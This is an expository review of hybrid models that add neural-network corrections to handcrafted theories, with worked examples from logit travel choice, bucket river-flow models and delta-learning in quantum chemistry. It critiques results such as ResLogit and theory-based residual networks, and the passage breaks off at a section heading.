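# Hybrid models that add a neural network to a handcrafted theory: residual and ensemble designs, and what they gain in prediction, interpretability and robustness

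## Theory models, neural networks and the reasons to combine them

A hybrid model combines a theory model, whose equations people wrote from their knowledge of a subject, with a neural network, which fits patterns in data. Hydrologists, weather forecasters, chemical engineers and transport economists all build such models, largely to combine the strengths of both. A theory model usually has few adjustable parameters, each with a meaning, but its equations leave things out. A neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, called weights. It can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs, and it often predicts better than the theory model. But people can't interpret its individual weights, and it can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data.

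Process engineers have worked on combining theory models with neural networks since the early 1990s and call this hybrid modelling. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024) explain in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* that control engineers use the somewhat wider term grey-box modelling. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who build computer replicas of industrial plants, report in *DNA* that safety-critical industry still prefers theory models because engineers can interpret them and rely on their stability, while purely data-driven models remain largely confined to academic research.

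### A logit model of travel choice

To predict how many commuters will take the bus, a planner needs a model of individual choice, and the most widely used one is the logit model. It is a random utility model, which assumes that a person gives each option k a score, or utility, Uₖ = Vₖ + εₖ, and picks the option with the highest score. The researcher writes Vₖ as a function of travel time, income and similar factors. The term εₖ collects all unobserved factors, such as a bad knee or a fondness for trains, and the researcher treats it as random.

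The usual assumption is that these random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve and has the cumulative form F(ε) = exp(−e^(−ε)). Option k wins when the random part of every rival j stays below Vₖ − Vⱼ + εₖ. To get the probability of that event, one multiplies the probabilities for all rivals and averages over the possible values of εₖ. With the substitution t = e^(−εₖ), the average becomes the integral of exp(−tS) over all positive t, where S is the sum of exp(Vⱼ − Vₖ) over all options, k included. That integral equals 1/S, which gives

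P(k) = exp(Vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax formula. Conversely, according to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), the economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that choice probabilities of this form arise only when the random parts have a Gumbel-type distribution.

*The Multinomial Logit Model*, a course chapter on commuting, works through the example of a traveller with a household income of $50,000 who can drive alone in 30 minutes, share a car in 35 or take transit in 50. Driving alone has a utility of 1.1 + 0.008 × 50 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.9. Similar sums give 0.4 for the shared car and −1.0 for transit, and softmax turns the three utilities into probabilities of 57%, 35% and 9%. Every number is easy to interpret. For instance, one extra minute of travel lowers an option's utility by 0.02. Adding the same amount to all three utilities leaves the probabilities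 unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between the constants, not the constants themselves. The modeller therefore sets the constant for transit to zero. This is a simple example of an identifiability problem, in which the data and the training rule don't fix a single value for each parameter of the theory.

The formula also limits how travelers can switch between options. Suppose the transit trip shrinks from 50 minutes to 40. Transit's share rises from 8.5% to 10.2%, but the ratio of solo drivers to car-sharers stays at 1.65, because it depends only on the utilities of those two options. In reality, a faster bus may draw more people out of shared cars than out of their own. The model would then be misspecified, meaning that no values of its parameters could make its equations match reality.

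Nearly every neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends in the same softmax formula as the logit model. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, conclude that the numbers entering the softmax can be treated as utilities, and the earlier layers as an automatic way of specifying the utility function, though a network can use millions of parameters where a logit utility often has fewer than ten. This interpretation puts the outputs of both models on the same scale, so a researcher can add them in a hybrid. However, a fully connected network computes the score of the bus from all the inputs, including the driving time, so the score no longer depends on the bus alone. This lets the network avoid the logit model's fixed ratio, but it also makes "utility" a looser term.

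### A bucket model of river flow

Hydrologists predict the flow of a river from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into it. Many of their theory models treat the catchment as a set of leaking buckets. In the simplest version, one of those that Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, describe, a single bucket collects the rain and loses water to evaporation and to the river:

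storage tomorrow = storage today + rain − evaporation − storage today / k

The recession parameter k, measured in days, sets how slowly the bucket drains. With 100 millimetres of water in store, k = 20 and no rain or evaporation, the river receives 5 millimetres on the first day, 4.75 on the second and about 4.5 on the third. With k = 100, the flow starts at 1 millimetre a day and lasts for months. Any change in the stored water equals the water that enters minus the water that leaves.

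The realistic version in the same study, the Simple Hydrological Model, has five stores and eight parameters. A snow store holds precipitation in cold weather and releases it as the temperature rises. The soil store passes on a fraction of the water it receives, equal to its filling level raised to a power β, so a half-full soil with β = 2 passes on a quarter. This water feeds two slower stores, while rain or meltwater above a threshold goes straight to a fast one. The river flow is the sum of what these three stores release. The equations have no term for water held back by a dam operator upstream, and no setting of the eight parameters can add one.

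The machine-learning alternative is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps an internal memory. Acuña Espinoza's group gave theirs 365 days of rain, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 22 fixed attributes of each catchment, and it predicted flow in British rivers better than the eight-parameter model did. The LSTM has no rule that conserves water, so it can compensate when rain gauges read too low, but a hydrologist cannot check how it accounts for the water.

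### Training data, test data and two sources of error

Researchers fit either kind of model by choosing the adjustable numbers that minimise a loss, a measure of error on known outcomes. For choices, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option a person chose, averaged over all people. For the traveller above, the loss is 0.56 if she drives alone and 2.46 if she takes transit. For the logit model, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to the classical method of maximum likelihood.

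A flexible model can come close to memorising the data it was fitted to, so a low loss on those data proves little. Researchers therefore test models on separate data. The British river study fitted its networks to data from October 1980 to December 1997 and tested them on data from 1998 to 2008. It also set aside the five years before 1980 as validation data, which are used to choose settings such as network size, so that the test data played no part in any choice.

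How far a fitted model falls short on new data has two sources. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, define them through three models: the truth, the best model that the chosen family of equations contains, and the model that the researcher obtains from a limited sample. With every loss taken as its expected value on new data,

loss(fitted) − loss(truth) = [loss(fitted) − loss(best in family)] + [loss(best in family) − loss(truth)]

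The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from random variation in the sample and grows when the family is too flexible for the data. The second is the approximation error, which arises when the family is too simple to contain the truth, and more data does not reduce it. A thousand years of records would determine the eight parameters of the bucket model very precisely, but the model would still fail to account for the dam. Since a binary logit model is a special case of a network, the best network can never have a larger approximation error than the best logit, so the theory's advantage is in estimation error.

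The size of that advantage is hard to judge because neural networks routinely break the classical condition that a model's complexity be small relative to the sample. Newer theory measures the complexity of a family of models by how well its members can match random coin flips attached to the data points (the Rademacher complexity), and twice this number is an upper bound on the estimation error. For a theory model, the bound shrinks roughly with √(v/N), where N is the sample size and v is usually close to the number of parameters. The corresponding bound for a network does not contain the number of weights. It depends on the network's depth, the size of the inputs, the sample size and the product, over all layers, of a measure of how large the weights are. A network with many small weights can therefore have a lower bound than one with fewer large weights. The bound can also lie far above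 the actual error. If every layer of a five-layer network contributes a factor of 3, for example, the product alone is 243. The theory thus explains why a huge network need not overfit, but it cannot show whether a particular one does.

In the 2018 study's simulations, the network beat binary logit in most scenarios, both in prediction and in recovering the true choice probabilities. The exception was when the modeller had complete knowledge of the choice task and the sample was below about 10,000. Larger samples improved the network's predictions but did little for the logit model's, a sign of approximation error in the logit model. Many travel surveys have fewer than 10,000 observations (the three that Wang, Mo and Zhao used had between 5,340 and 8,418), but modellers rarely have complete knowledge of a choice task.

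In a hybrid, the theory supplies most of the shape and leaves the network less to learn, which is meant to keep both errors small. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch use a simple count to show how this reduces the data needed. If three factors affect an outcome and each takes a high or a low value, a full set of experiments has 2³ = 8 runs. If theory already gives the effect of one factor, four runs are enough, and the model can also predict outcomes at untested values of that factor. In their example, the known effect multiplies the network's output. When the network's output is added to the theory's instead, they expect the gain mainly within the range of the training data. They also note that an error in the theory biases the hybrid and limits its performance, so the benefit depends on how accurate the theory is.

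### Prediction, interpretability and robustness

Whether a hybrid is worth building depends on how well it predicts, how interpretable it is and how robust it is. Prediction is the easiest to define, as the loss or the share of correct answers on test data. These two measures can disagree, because a model that gives the chosen option a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both count as correct, but the first has a much higher cross-entropy.

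Interpretability has two senses, and authors do not always make clear which one they mean. In the narrow sense, a person can follow the whole model from input to output, as one can do by hand for a single-bucket model. In the other sense, the model's behaviour and parameters agree with accepted knowledge, for example that a higher fare lowers the share of bus riders or that dry soil holds back more water. A model can be interpretable in only one of these senses. A bucket model with its stores in an absurd order is easy to follow but false, while a network that nobody can follow may respond to fares as travellers do.

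Wang, Mo and Zhao adopt the second sense. The 2018 study measures it with the interpretation loss, the average squared gap between the true and the estimated choice probabilities. The argument for this measure is that economists derive most of what they want (price elasticities, market shares, the money value of an hour saved) from the probability function, and that a network's weights are a poor source because different sets of weights produce the same function. The argument is sound, but the measure has two limitations. The true probabilities are known only in simulations, so researchers using survey data have to rely on accepted knowledge. The measure also does not evaluate parameters, so it does not help a hydrologist who wants to know whether k still describes soil drainage once a network is added to the model.

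Robustness also has two senses. Perturbation robustness is how little the predictions change when the inputs change slightly, either at random or because an adversary picks the worst small change. For example, a model should not predict that half the city will switch to the bus after a 10-cent fare cut. Robustness to distribution shift is how well the model predicts under conditions that differ from those of the training data, such as a drought after a run of wet years or the arrival of self-driving taxis. A model can have one kind of robustness without the other, since one that always gives the same forecast is unaffected by small input changes but useless in a drought. Theory does not guarantee good predictions under distribution shift either. Yang, Xu and colleagues note that mechanistic models can also perform markedly worse under unfamiliar operating conditions.

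Wang, Mo and Zhao summarize the case for combining choice models with neural networks in a table. They rate networks high on prediction but low on interpretability and robustness, choice models low on prediction but high on the other two, and hybrids high on all three. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments support it only with exceptions.

### Early history

In chemical engineering, this line of work begins with *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling* (Psichogios and Ungar, 1992), which models a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow on nutrients that operators add over time. Psichogios and Ungar kept the equations they trusted and used a neural network to estimate process parameters that nobody could measure and that were hard to derive from first principles. Their hybrid interpolated and extrapolated better than a standard network. The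 network supplied parameters to the equations rather than correcting their output. In statistics, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) does correct the output. It treats reality as a computer model at its best parameter values plus a discrepancy, and estimates the parameters and the discrepancy together. One of its examples uses data from a radiation release at Tomsk. The discrepancy is modelled with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve with its own margin of uncertainty. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* applies the method to 63 timed drops of a plastic ball, where gravity is the parameter and air resistance may be part of what the model misses. The chapter also explains that a flexible discrepancy can make up for a poor parameter value, so a good fit does not guarantee that the value is right.

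The word "residual" has a separate origin in deep learning. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that plain networks got worse with more layers, even on their own training data. In a test on ImageNet photographs, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. They instead had each group of layers learn only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x between the desired output H(x) and the input x, and added x back through a shortcut. The error at 34 layers fell to 25.0%. Wang, Mo and Zhao replaced this shortcut, which contains no theory, with a logit model or a model of how people weigh risk or delay, and added a network that learns what the theory does not capture.

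### The main designs

Builders can also mix designs. In the models of brain disease in *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026), one network prepares raw data for the theory model while another learns its residual. The basic designs are these:

- An added correction, where the prediction is the theory's output plus the network's output. The modeller fits the theory first and freezes it, or trains both parts at once.
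- A weighted sum, (1 − δ) × theory + δ × network, where δ lies between 0 and 1.
- An average of separately trained models, or a rule that switches between them.
- A network, or another learning method, that takes the theory's prediction as one of its inputs.
- A correction inside a simulation, where the network adjusts the state or the parameters at each time step and so affects every later step.

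## Adding a learned correction to the theory's output

The simplest hybrid design is the added correction:

prediction = theory(x; θ) + network(x; w)

The inputs are x, the theory's few parameters are θ, and the network's many weights are w. The network has to approximate the residual, the part of the target that the theory does not explain.

The leaking bucket with k = 20 releases 5, 4.75 and about 4.5 millimetres on three dry days. If a dam operator upstream holds water back on the third day, so that the river carries only 2 millimetres, the residuals are 0, 0 and about −2.5. The network need not share the theory's inputs, so it can use the reservoir level to learn when to subtract from the theory's prediction. Where the network's output is zero, the hybrid's prediction equals the theory's.

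### Sequential and joint training

Sequential training fits one part at a time. For a numerical target y, such as river flow, and N observations, the steps are:

1. Choose θ to minimise the theory's own average squared error, (1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ − theory(xᵢ; θ)]². Call the result θ̂.
2. Freeze θ̂ and compute the residual of every observation, rᵢ = yᵢ − theory(xᵢ; θ̂).
3. Choose w to minimise (1/N) Σᵢ [rᵢ − network(xᵢ; w)]², and stop when the error on validation data no longer falls.
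4. For a new input, run both parts and add their outputs.

Travel choices require a change to steps 2 and 3, because nobody observes a utility and so there is no residual to compute. Wang and colleagues first fit the logit model by minimising cross-entropy. They then hold its utilities V̂ fixed and minimise cross-entropy again, this time over the network's weights. Apart from a weight δ that they place between the two parts, the second loss is

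−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ), with P = softmax(V̂ + network(x; w))

where yᵢ is the option that person i chose. The theory enters this second stage only as a fixed number added to each option's score.

Joint training minimises a single loss over both sets of parameters:

L(θ, w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ − theory(xᵢ; θ) − network(xᵢ; w)]²

1. Set starting values for θ and w.
2. Draw a small batch of observations and compute the hybrid's predictions and errors.
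3. Compute the gradients ∂L/∂θ and ∂L/∂w, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter.
4. Move both sets a small step against their gradients: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ and w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the validation loss stops falling.

Joint training needs a theory whose equations a computer can differentiate. Sequential training needs only the theory's outputs, so it also works with decades-old simulation code. On the training data, the best joint fit can never be worse than the sequential one, because joint training could also reach the sequential solution. Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer sequential training, because a network trained alongside the theory may learn patterns that the theory could have explained. The theory then no longer stabilises the utilities, and its parameters can lose their meaning. However, fitting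 the theory alone distorts its parameters to make up for missing terms. For example, if the dam closes often enough, the best-fitting k describes neither the soil nor the dam.

### The scale on which the parts add

Suppose a logit model gives the bus a utility of 1.0 and the car a utility of 1.5. The probability of the bus is e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^1.5) = 0.38. If the network adds 0.8 to the utility of the bus, the utility becomes 1.8 and the probability rises to 0.57. Adding 0.8 to the probability instead would give 1.18, which is not a valid probability.

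A correction of +0.8 to the bus's utility always multiplies the odds of bus against car by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If the bus's utility starts 4.5 below the car's, this raises the probability of choosing the bus only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 1 and makes them sum to 1, whatever the network adds.

Adding a correction is less convenient when the theory's output is a list of ones and zeros. *Learning to Route via Theory-Guided Residual Network* (Liu, Zheng and Li, 2021) predicts the routes that drivers take through a city. Its theory is A*, a search algorithm that finds the fastest route and marks each road with a one if it is on the route and a zero if it is not. The model adds a network's output directly to these values. The roads with high sums may not connect the origin to the destination, so a repair step gives each road a weight of one minus its sum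 and searches for the connected path with the lowest total weight. The hybrid beat all the baselines on vehicle routes from Hangzhou, Porto and Beijing. However, the training loss uses the values from before the repair, so training does not directly optimise the final routes.

The hybrid can make a similar error with river flow by predicting a value below zero. If the network has learned to subtract 2.5 millimetres when the dam closes, and the bucket releases only 1 millimetre in a dry month, the hybrid predicts a flow of −1.5 millimetres. A hydrologist can avoid this by modelling the logarithm of the flow. The dam's effect on the third day is then ln(2/4.5) = −0.81. Adding this to the logarithm multiplies any flow by 0.44, so 1 millimetre becomes 0.44.

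When physics fixes the answer at certain points, the correction should be zero there. Gorpinich, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Data and Physics*, correct a simplified simulation of heat in an iron plate with one edge held at 298 kelvin. Their network receives the simulated temperatures and predicts the gap to a more realistic simulation. They set its output to zero along that edge, so the corrected temperatures still satisfy the boundary condition.

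### When a residual is easier to learn than the whole target

A good theory leaves the network a target that varies less. Suppose a learner with a given amount of data has a typical error of 5% of its target's spread. If the target varies by 100 units, the typical error is 5 units. If the theory explains most of that variation and the residual varies by only 10 units, the error is 0.5 units. This assumes that the residual is as smooth as the original target. If the residual changes more sharply between neighbouring inputs, the network needs more training points to capture it.

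Bhowmik, Pask and Suryanarayana (2026), in *On-the-fly Δ-machine learned force fields for warm dense matter*, chose their theory with this in mind. Warm dense matter is the hot, compressed material found inside giant planets and stars. Its ions repel each other strongly at short range, and the repulsion changes so quickly with distance that a small training set samples it poorly. They describe it with the Yukawa model, in which the energy of two ions at distance r is

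V(r) = c + A e^(−μr) / r

The simulation first runs some steps with density functional theory (DFT), a standard but computationally demanding quantum calculation, to fit the Yukawa model's parameters A, μ and c. It then fixes these parameters, runs more DFT steps and records the differences between DFT and the Yukawa model. A statistical learner builds the correction from these differences. In tests on carbon, the combination had significantly lower errors than the same kind of learner without the Yukawa model, with a similar amount of computation. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts from similarity to known examples, rather than a neural network, but the training is purely sequential.

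Subtracting a theory can also make the target harder to learn. The residual is the truth minus the theory, so it contains every error of the theory with the sign reversed. If a choice model's utility for the bus drops sharply once a trip exceeds 50 minutes, while real travellers lose interest gradually, the residual contains a jump that does not exist in reality, and the network has to use some of its data to learn that jump. With a bad enough theory, the same network would predict better if it were trained on the outcome directly.

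### Delta-learning in quantum chemistry

Chemists call the residual design delta-learning, and their results are the clearest evidence for it. The target is usually the result of another calculation, so it contains no measurement noise, and researchers can produce as many training examples as their computing time allows. Quantum chemistry also has a series of increasingly accurate methods, from rough ones that take seconds to coupled-cluster theory, whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons multiplies the time by 128.

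Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, established the approach, although others had combined cheap theories with machine learning before. Their correction for a new molecule R is a weighted sum over N training molecules:

target(R) ≈ theory(R) + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−|Rᵢ − R| / σ)

Training molecules similar to R count most, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades. This is again a kernel method. The main test used 6,095 molecules that all have the formula C₇H₁₀O₂ but differ in structure. The target was the energy needed to break each molecule into atoms, according to an accurate method called G4MP2. Chemists measure such energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and regard an error of 1 as chemical accuracy. The average errors on molecules outside the training set were:

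| Training molecules | Correction added to PM7, a fast and rough theory | Correction added to B3LYP, a slower DFT method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (theory alone) | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

In a parallel test on the same molecules, every corrected theory beat the same learner trained on the target without a theory.

A theory's average error was a poor guide to how accurate it would be after correction. For the energy of a molecule's outermost electrons, the rough ZINDO method had an average error of 0.78 electronvolts, which a correction trained on 1,000 molecules reduced to 0.23. The more sophisticated PBE0 method had an error of more than 2 electronvolts, but the correction brought it below 0.1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues infer that PBE0's errors vary more smoothly from one molecule to the next, which makes them easier to correct even though they are larger.

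The same study shows how a theory's mistakes persist in the hybrid. Across about 134,000 organic molecules, PM7 differed from B3LYP by 7.2 kcal/mol on average, and a correction trained on 10,000 of them reduced this to 3.0. But for the worst molecule, PM7 was wrong by 86 kcal/mol, and the correction still left an error of 58. Refitting PM7's parameters to the target before adding the correction helped only when the training set had no more than 1,000 molecules.

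Neural networks also benefit from learning a correction. In *Enhancing Activation Energy Predictions under Data Constraints Using Graph Neural Networks*, Chang, Tsai and Li (2025) predicted the energy barriers of chemical reactions. Their network's average error was 6.16 kcal/mol when it predicted coupled-cluster barriers directly, and 3.85 kcal/mol when it predicted the difference between these and the barriers from GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate method.

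A recent general-purpose method builds on the same theory. Chen and Dral (2025), in *AIQM2*, compute the energy of a molecule as

E = E(GFN2-xTB*) + E(average of eight neural networks) + E(dispersion)

The asterisk marks a version of GFN2-xTB without its term for dispersion, a weak, long-range attraction between atoms. A standard formula is used to calculate dispersion separately. Chen and Dral first trained the networks on differences between DFT and GFN2-xTB*, then froze some layers and retrained the rest on a smaller set of differences from coupled-cluster energies. In this second stage they subtracted the dispersion energy from the target, because the model adds it back when it makes predictions. Forces are slopes of the energy, so correcting the energy also corrects the forces. Other properties, such as the distribution of electric charge, come from the uncorrected theory.

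Chen and Dral applied AIQM2 to a reaction that can end in two different products. GFN2-xTB alone missed the energies of the products by more than 25 kcal/mol, while AIQM2 came within about 2 kcal/mol of the coupled-cluster values. AIQM2 predicted a barrier of 19.0 kcal/mol, close to the coupled-cluster value of 19.1. Simulating a thousand reactions took 100 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 160 processor-years for B3LYP, the method earlier researchers had used. The predicted ratio of the two products changed from 1:10 with B3LYP to 1:52 with AIQM2. AIQM2's eight networks disagreed by 1.7 to 2.5 kcal/mol on these energies, far above Chen and Dral's reliability threshold of 0.36, so part of the close match on the barrier may be luck.

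On a standard set of benchmarks for reaction barriers, AIQM2 reduced the weighted average error to 2.24 kcal/mol, from 5.45 for its predecessor AIQM1. Both methods add a network to a theory, so this comparison is weak evidence about delta-learning itself. A test on different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, whose energies differ by about 100 kcal/mol, is more informative because the networks' inputs cover only nearby atoms and the theory has to supply the long-range effects. AIQM2's average error on this test was 3.18 kcal/mol.

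When a network corrects a theory, it can also be trained on small systems and applied to larger ones for which training data would be impractical to compute. Coupled-cluster calculations on bulk liquid water take an enormous amount of computation, so *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (O'Neill, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on DFT calculations of the liquid and a second on the difference between DFT and coupled-cluster energies in clusters of up to about 23 molecules. The first network stands in for DFT, the handcrafted theory, and the second corrects it. The forces from the second network were on average a hundred times smaller than those from the first. One DFT method underestimated water's density by 10%, and the correction brought it close to the measured value. The final model, which started from a DFT method closer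 to coupled cluster, gave 0.989 grams per cubic centimetre against a measured 0.997.

Delta-learning is slower than using a network alone, because every prediction requires a run of the theory. *How to construct and use delta-learning models* (2024), by AIQM1's developers, acknowledges this drawback but gives an example where AIQM1 predicts correct bond lengths for a fullerene, a cage of carbon atoms, and a faster pure network fails. The slowdown is small when the theory itself is fast. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) describes another correction to GFN2-xTB, which aims to produce coupled-cluster energies in essentially the same computing time as GFN2-xTB alone.

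These gains may be smaller in other fields. The variables in a travel survey don't fully explain people's choices, so even a perfect correction would leave a sizeable error. Few theories in transport or hydrology are as accurate as B3LYP.

### ResLogit

For travel choice, Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, build the correction in layers, each of which changes the utilities a little. With V as the list of logit utilities and one square matrix Cₘ per layer, the model is

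h₀ = V
hₘ = hₘ₋₁ − ln(1 + exp(Cₘ hₘ₋₁)), for m = 1, …, M
P = softmax(h_M)

The total correction is the sum of what the layers subtract. Each matrix has one row and one column per travel option, and the entry in row i and column j sets how the score of option j affects that of option i. If all entries are zero, every layer subtracts ln 2 (about 0.69) from every option's score, so the probabilities do not change and the model is an ordinary logit.

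The layers can remove the logit model's fixed ratio between the probabilities of two options. Wong and Farooq use the classic example of a car and two buses, one red and one blue, that are otherwise identical. All three options have a utility of 1, so a logit model gives each a probability of one third. A traveller who is indifferent between car and bus should choose the car half of the time. Wong and Farooq take one layer, set the entries that link the two buses to 1 and set all others to 0. The layer then subtracts 1.31 from the utility of each bus and 0.69 from that of the car, which changes the probabilities to 48% for the car and 26% for each bus. They picked these entries by hand, so the example shows only that the formula can represent the pattern.

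They then trained the logit coefficients and the matrices jointly on 42,256 trips that smartphones had recorded in Montreal in 2016, and held out another 18,109. There are seven travel options, so each matrix has 49 entries, and sixteen layers add 784 parameters to the logit model's 138. Accuracy on the held-out trips rose from 72.0% to 76.7%. Ordinary networks with the same numbers of layers fitted the held-out trips worse than the plain logit model did.

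The gain over the logit model is large for so few extra parameters, but Wong and Farooq used the held-out trips both to decide when to stop training and to report accuracy, which inflates the result. They also trained the ordinary networks without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting, so those networks were a weak baseline. The added layers receive only the seven utilities, so a factor that has no term in the logit model, such as rain, cannot affect the correction.

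### Boosting and ordinary residual networks

Gradient boosting, a popular machine-learning method for tabular data, also adds models in stages. It starts from a crude prediction, such as the average, and computes how a small change in each prediction would affect the loss. It then fits a small decision tree to the changes that would reduce the loss, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats, often hundreds of times. The desired change is proportional to the residual with squared error, and equals the outcome minus the predicted probability with cross-entropy. If the traveller in the earlier example takes the bus, the desired change under cross-entropy is 1 − 0.38 = +0.62 for the bus and −0.62 for the car.

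Sequential training therefore resembles boosting that starts from the theory and adds one stage. Wang and colleagues point out that boosting typically combines many weak models, whereas a hybrid combines a fairly weak theory with a powerful network, though they concede that the line between the two methods is fine. One large network can overfit in a single stage, so constraining it matters more than constraining each model in boosting. Joint training has no counterpart in standard boosting, which never revises an earlier stage.

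Residual hybrids resemble ordinary residual networks more in form than in purpose. In the image networks of He, Zhang and colleagues, shortcuts mainly make deep networks easier to train, and they usually carry intermediate results with no meaning outside the network. In a residual hybrid, the shortcut carries a theory's prediction on the scale of the target, and there is usually only one addition, at the end. If the hybrid's network learns nothing, the hybrid returns the theory's prediction, whereas a block of an image network that learns nothing returns its own input. The theory also adds outside knowledge, which helps even when the network is shallow.

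ResLogit's first shortcut carries the logit utilities, and the later ones keep a deep stack of layers trainable. In an ordinary 16-layer network, the training signal that reaches the first coefficients is a product of 16 factors, one per layer. If each factor is 0.5, the product is about 0.000015, and the coefficients barely change. A shortcut adds 1 to each factor, so a layer that contributes nothing still passes the signal on at full strength. In the Montreal experiment, the ordinary networks stopped improving at four layers, while ResLogit's error kept falling up to sixteen.

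## The weight between theory and network

Delta-learning and ResLogit add the network's correction at full strength. Wang and colleagues put a dial between the two parts. In their theory-based residual network, the utility of option k is

Vₖ = (1 − δ) × theoryₖ(x; θ) + δ × networkₖ(x; w)

The researcher sets δ before training the network, from 0 for the theory alone to 1 for the network alone. Suppose a logit model gives the bus a utility of 1.0 and the car 1.5, while a network gives the bus 3.0 and the car 1.0. The probability of the bus is 0.38 under the logit model, 0.44 with δ = 0.1, 0.68 with δ = 0.5, and 0.88 under the network. Wang and colleagues intend the theory's share to prevent overfitting and the network's share to prevent underfitting.

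### Three theories and three data sets

The formula works with any theory that gives each option a score, and Wang and colleagues tried three.

The first hybrid uses a logit model of travel choice and data from an online survey in Singapore, which *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data* (2019) also analyses. Respondents gave 8,418 answers, choosing each time between walking, public transport, driving, ride sharing and an on-demand self-driving car. These are stated preferences, meaning that people said what they would do on a hypothetical trip.

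Another hybrid uses prospect theory, a model of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The theory scores a gamble by summing π(p) × v(x) over its outcomes, where x is a gain or loss, v(x) its subjective value, p its probability and π(p) the weight people give that probability. Losses count roughly twice as much as equal gains. Suppose a coin toss wins $100 or loses $60. If each outcome has a weight of 0.42 and losses count 2.25 times, the score is 0.42 × 100 − 0.42 × 2.25 × 60 = −14.7, so the theory predicts that people tend to refuse the bet, although it is worth $20 on average.

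The last hybrid uses hyperbolic discounting, which describes how people value delayed rewards. In its simplest form, the score of a payment is amount / (1 + r × delay). With r = 0.1 per week, $120 in four weeks scores 85.7, while $100 today scores 100. Delaying both payments by 20 weeks changes the scores to 35.3 and 33.3, so the larger payment now scores higher. A constant discount rate cannot produce this reversal, because the comparison would then depend only on the gap between the two dates.

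In all three cases softmax turns the weighted sum into probabilities, and Wang and colleagues use sequential training.

### What δ does to the complexity bound

Wang and colleagues justify δ with the Rademacher complexity. For N data points with random signs σᵢ = ±1 (the coin flips), it is the average of the largest value that (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) can take over all models f in the family. In the hybrid family, f = (1 − δ)t + δg, where t is any version of the theory and g any version of the network. The choice of t doesn't restrict the choice of g, so the largest value of the sum is the sum of the two largest values:

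R(hybrid) = (1 − δ) × R(theory) + δ × R(network)

R(theory) is roughly √(v/N), with v close to the number of parameters. For a network of depth D, a standard bound is

R(network) ≤ (√(2 ln D) + 1) × (size of the inputs) × (product of the layers' weight norms) / √N

Suppose a theory has 10 parameters, there are 6,770 training observations with inputs of size 1, and the network has three layers, each with a weight norm of 3. The theory's complexity is then about 0.04 and the network's bound is about 0.81. With δ = 0.008, the hybrid's bound is 0.992 × 0.04 + 0.008 × 0.81, or about 0.045. Ignoring a constant from the softmax and the loss, the bound on the estimation error is twice these numbers, or 0.09 for the hybrid and 1.6 for the network. A model that gave each of five options an equal chance would have a cross-entropy of 1.6, so the network's bound is useless here, while the hybrid's would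 be a real guarantee.

The calculation assumes that the weight norms stay at 3 when δ falls. If the weights can grow until the product of their norms is 125 times greater, the factor of 0.008 cancels out and the hybrid's bound is as loose as the network's.

### Accuracy on the test data

With a three-layer network, the models predicted these shares of the test choices correctly:

| Theory in the hybrid | Theory alone | Best hybrid | Network alone |
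|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50.6% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Prospect theory | 69.2% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 56.7% | 77.6% | 71.2% |

The hybrids were more accurate than their theories by 6.4 points for the logit model, 20.0 for prospect theory and 20.9 for hyperbolic discounting. The network alone achieved most of that gain, beating the same theories by 5.2, 19.1 and 14.5 points. The hybrids beat the network by 1.2, 0.9 and 6.4 points, and Wang and colleagues call the improvement in prediction over networks modest.

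The discounting result is hard to explain. The best δ was 0.9, so the theory had a weight of only 0.1, and on its own it does little better than chance if each question offered two payments. Training at δ = 0.9 is almost the same as training the network alone (δ = 1), yet the accuracies differ by 6.4 points. The theory may supply a useful curve that the network had trouble learning, since dividing by a delay is hard for a small network. Or results may vary a lot with the random starting point, and the network alone may have started from a bad one. Repeating both runs from, say, twenty different starting points would show which explanation is right.

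The accuracy figures also don't show a serious failure. With a five-layer network and δ = 0.008, the logit hybrid had a test cross-entropy of 3.118, against 1.254 for the plain logit model. This means that the plain model gave the chosen option a probability of about 29% (the geometric mean over all answers), while the hybrid gave it 4%, much worse than the 20% from treating all five options as equally likely. A model can have such a high cross-entropy and still be reasonably accurate if its wrong predictions give the chosen option almost no probability. For example, giving the chosen option a probability of one in ten billion for a tenth of the respondents adds 2.3 to the average. A planner who adds up the probabilities to forecast ridership would do better with the plain logit model.

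### How much of the gain is noise

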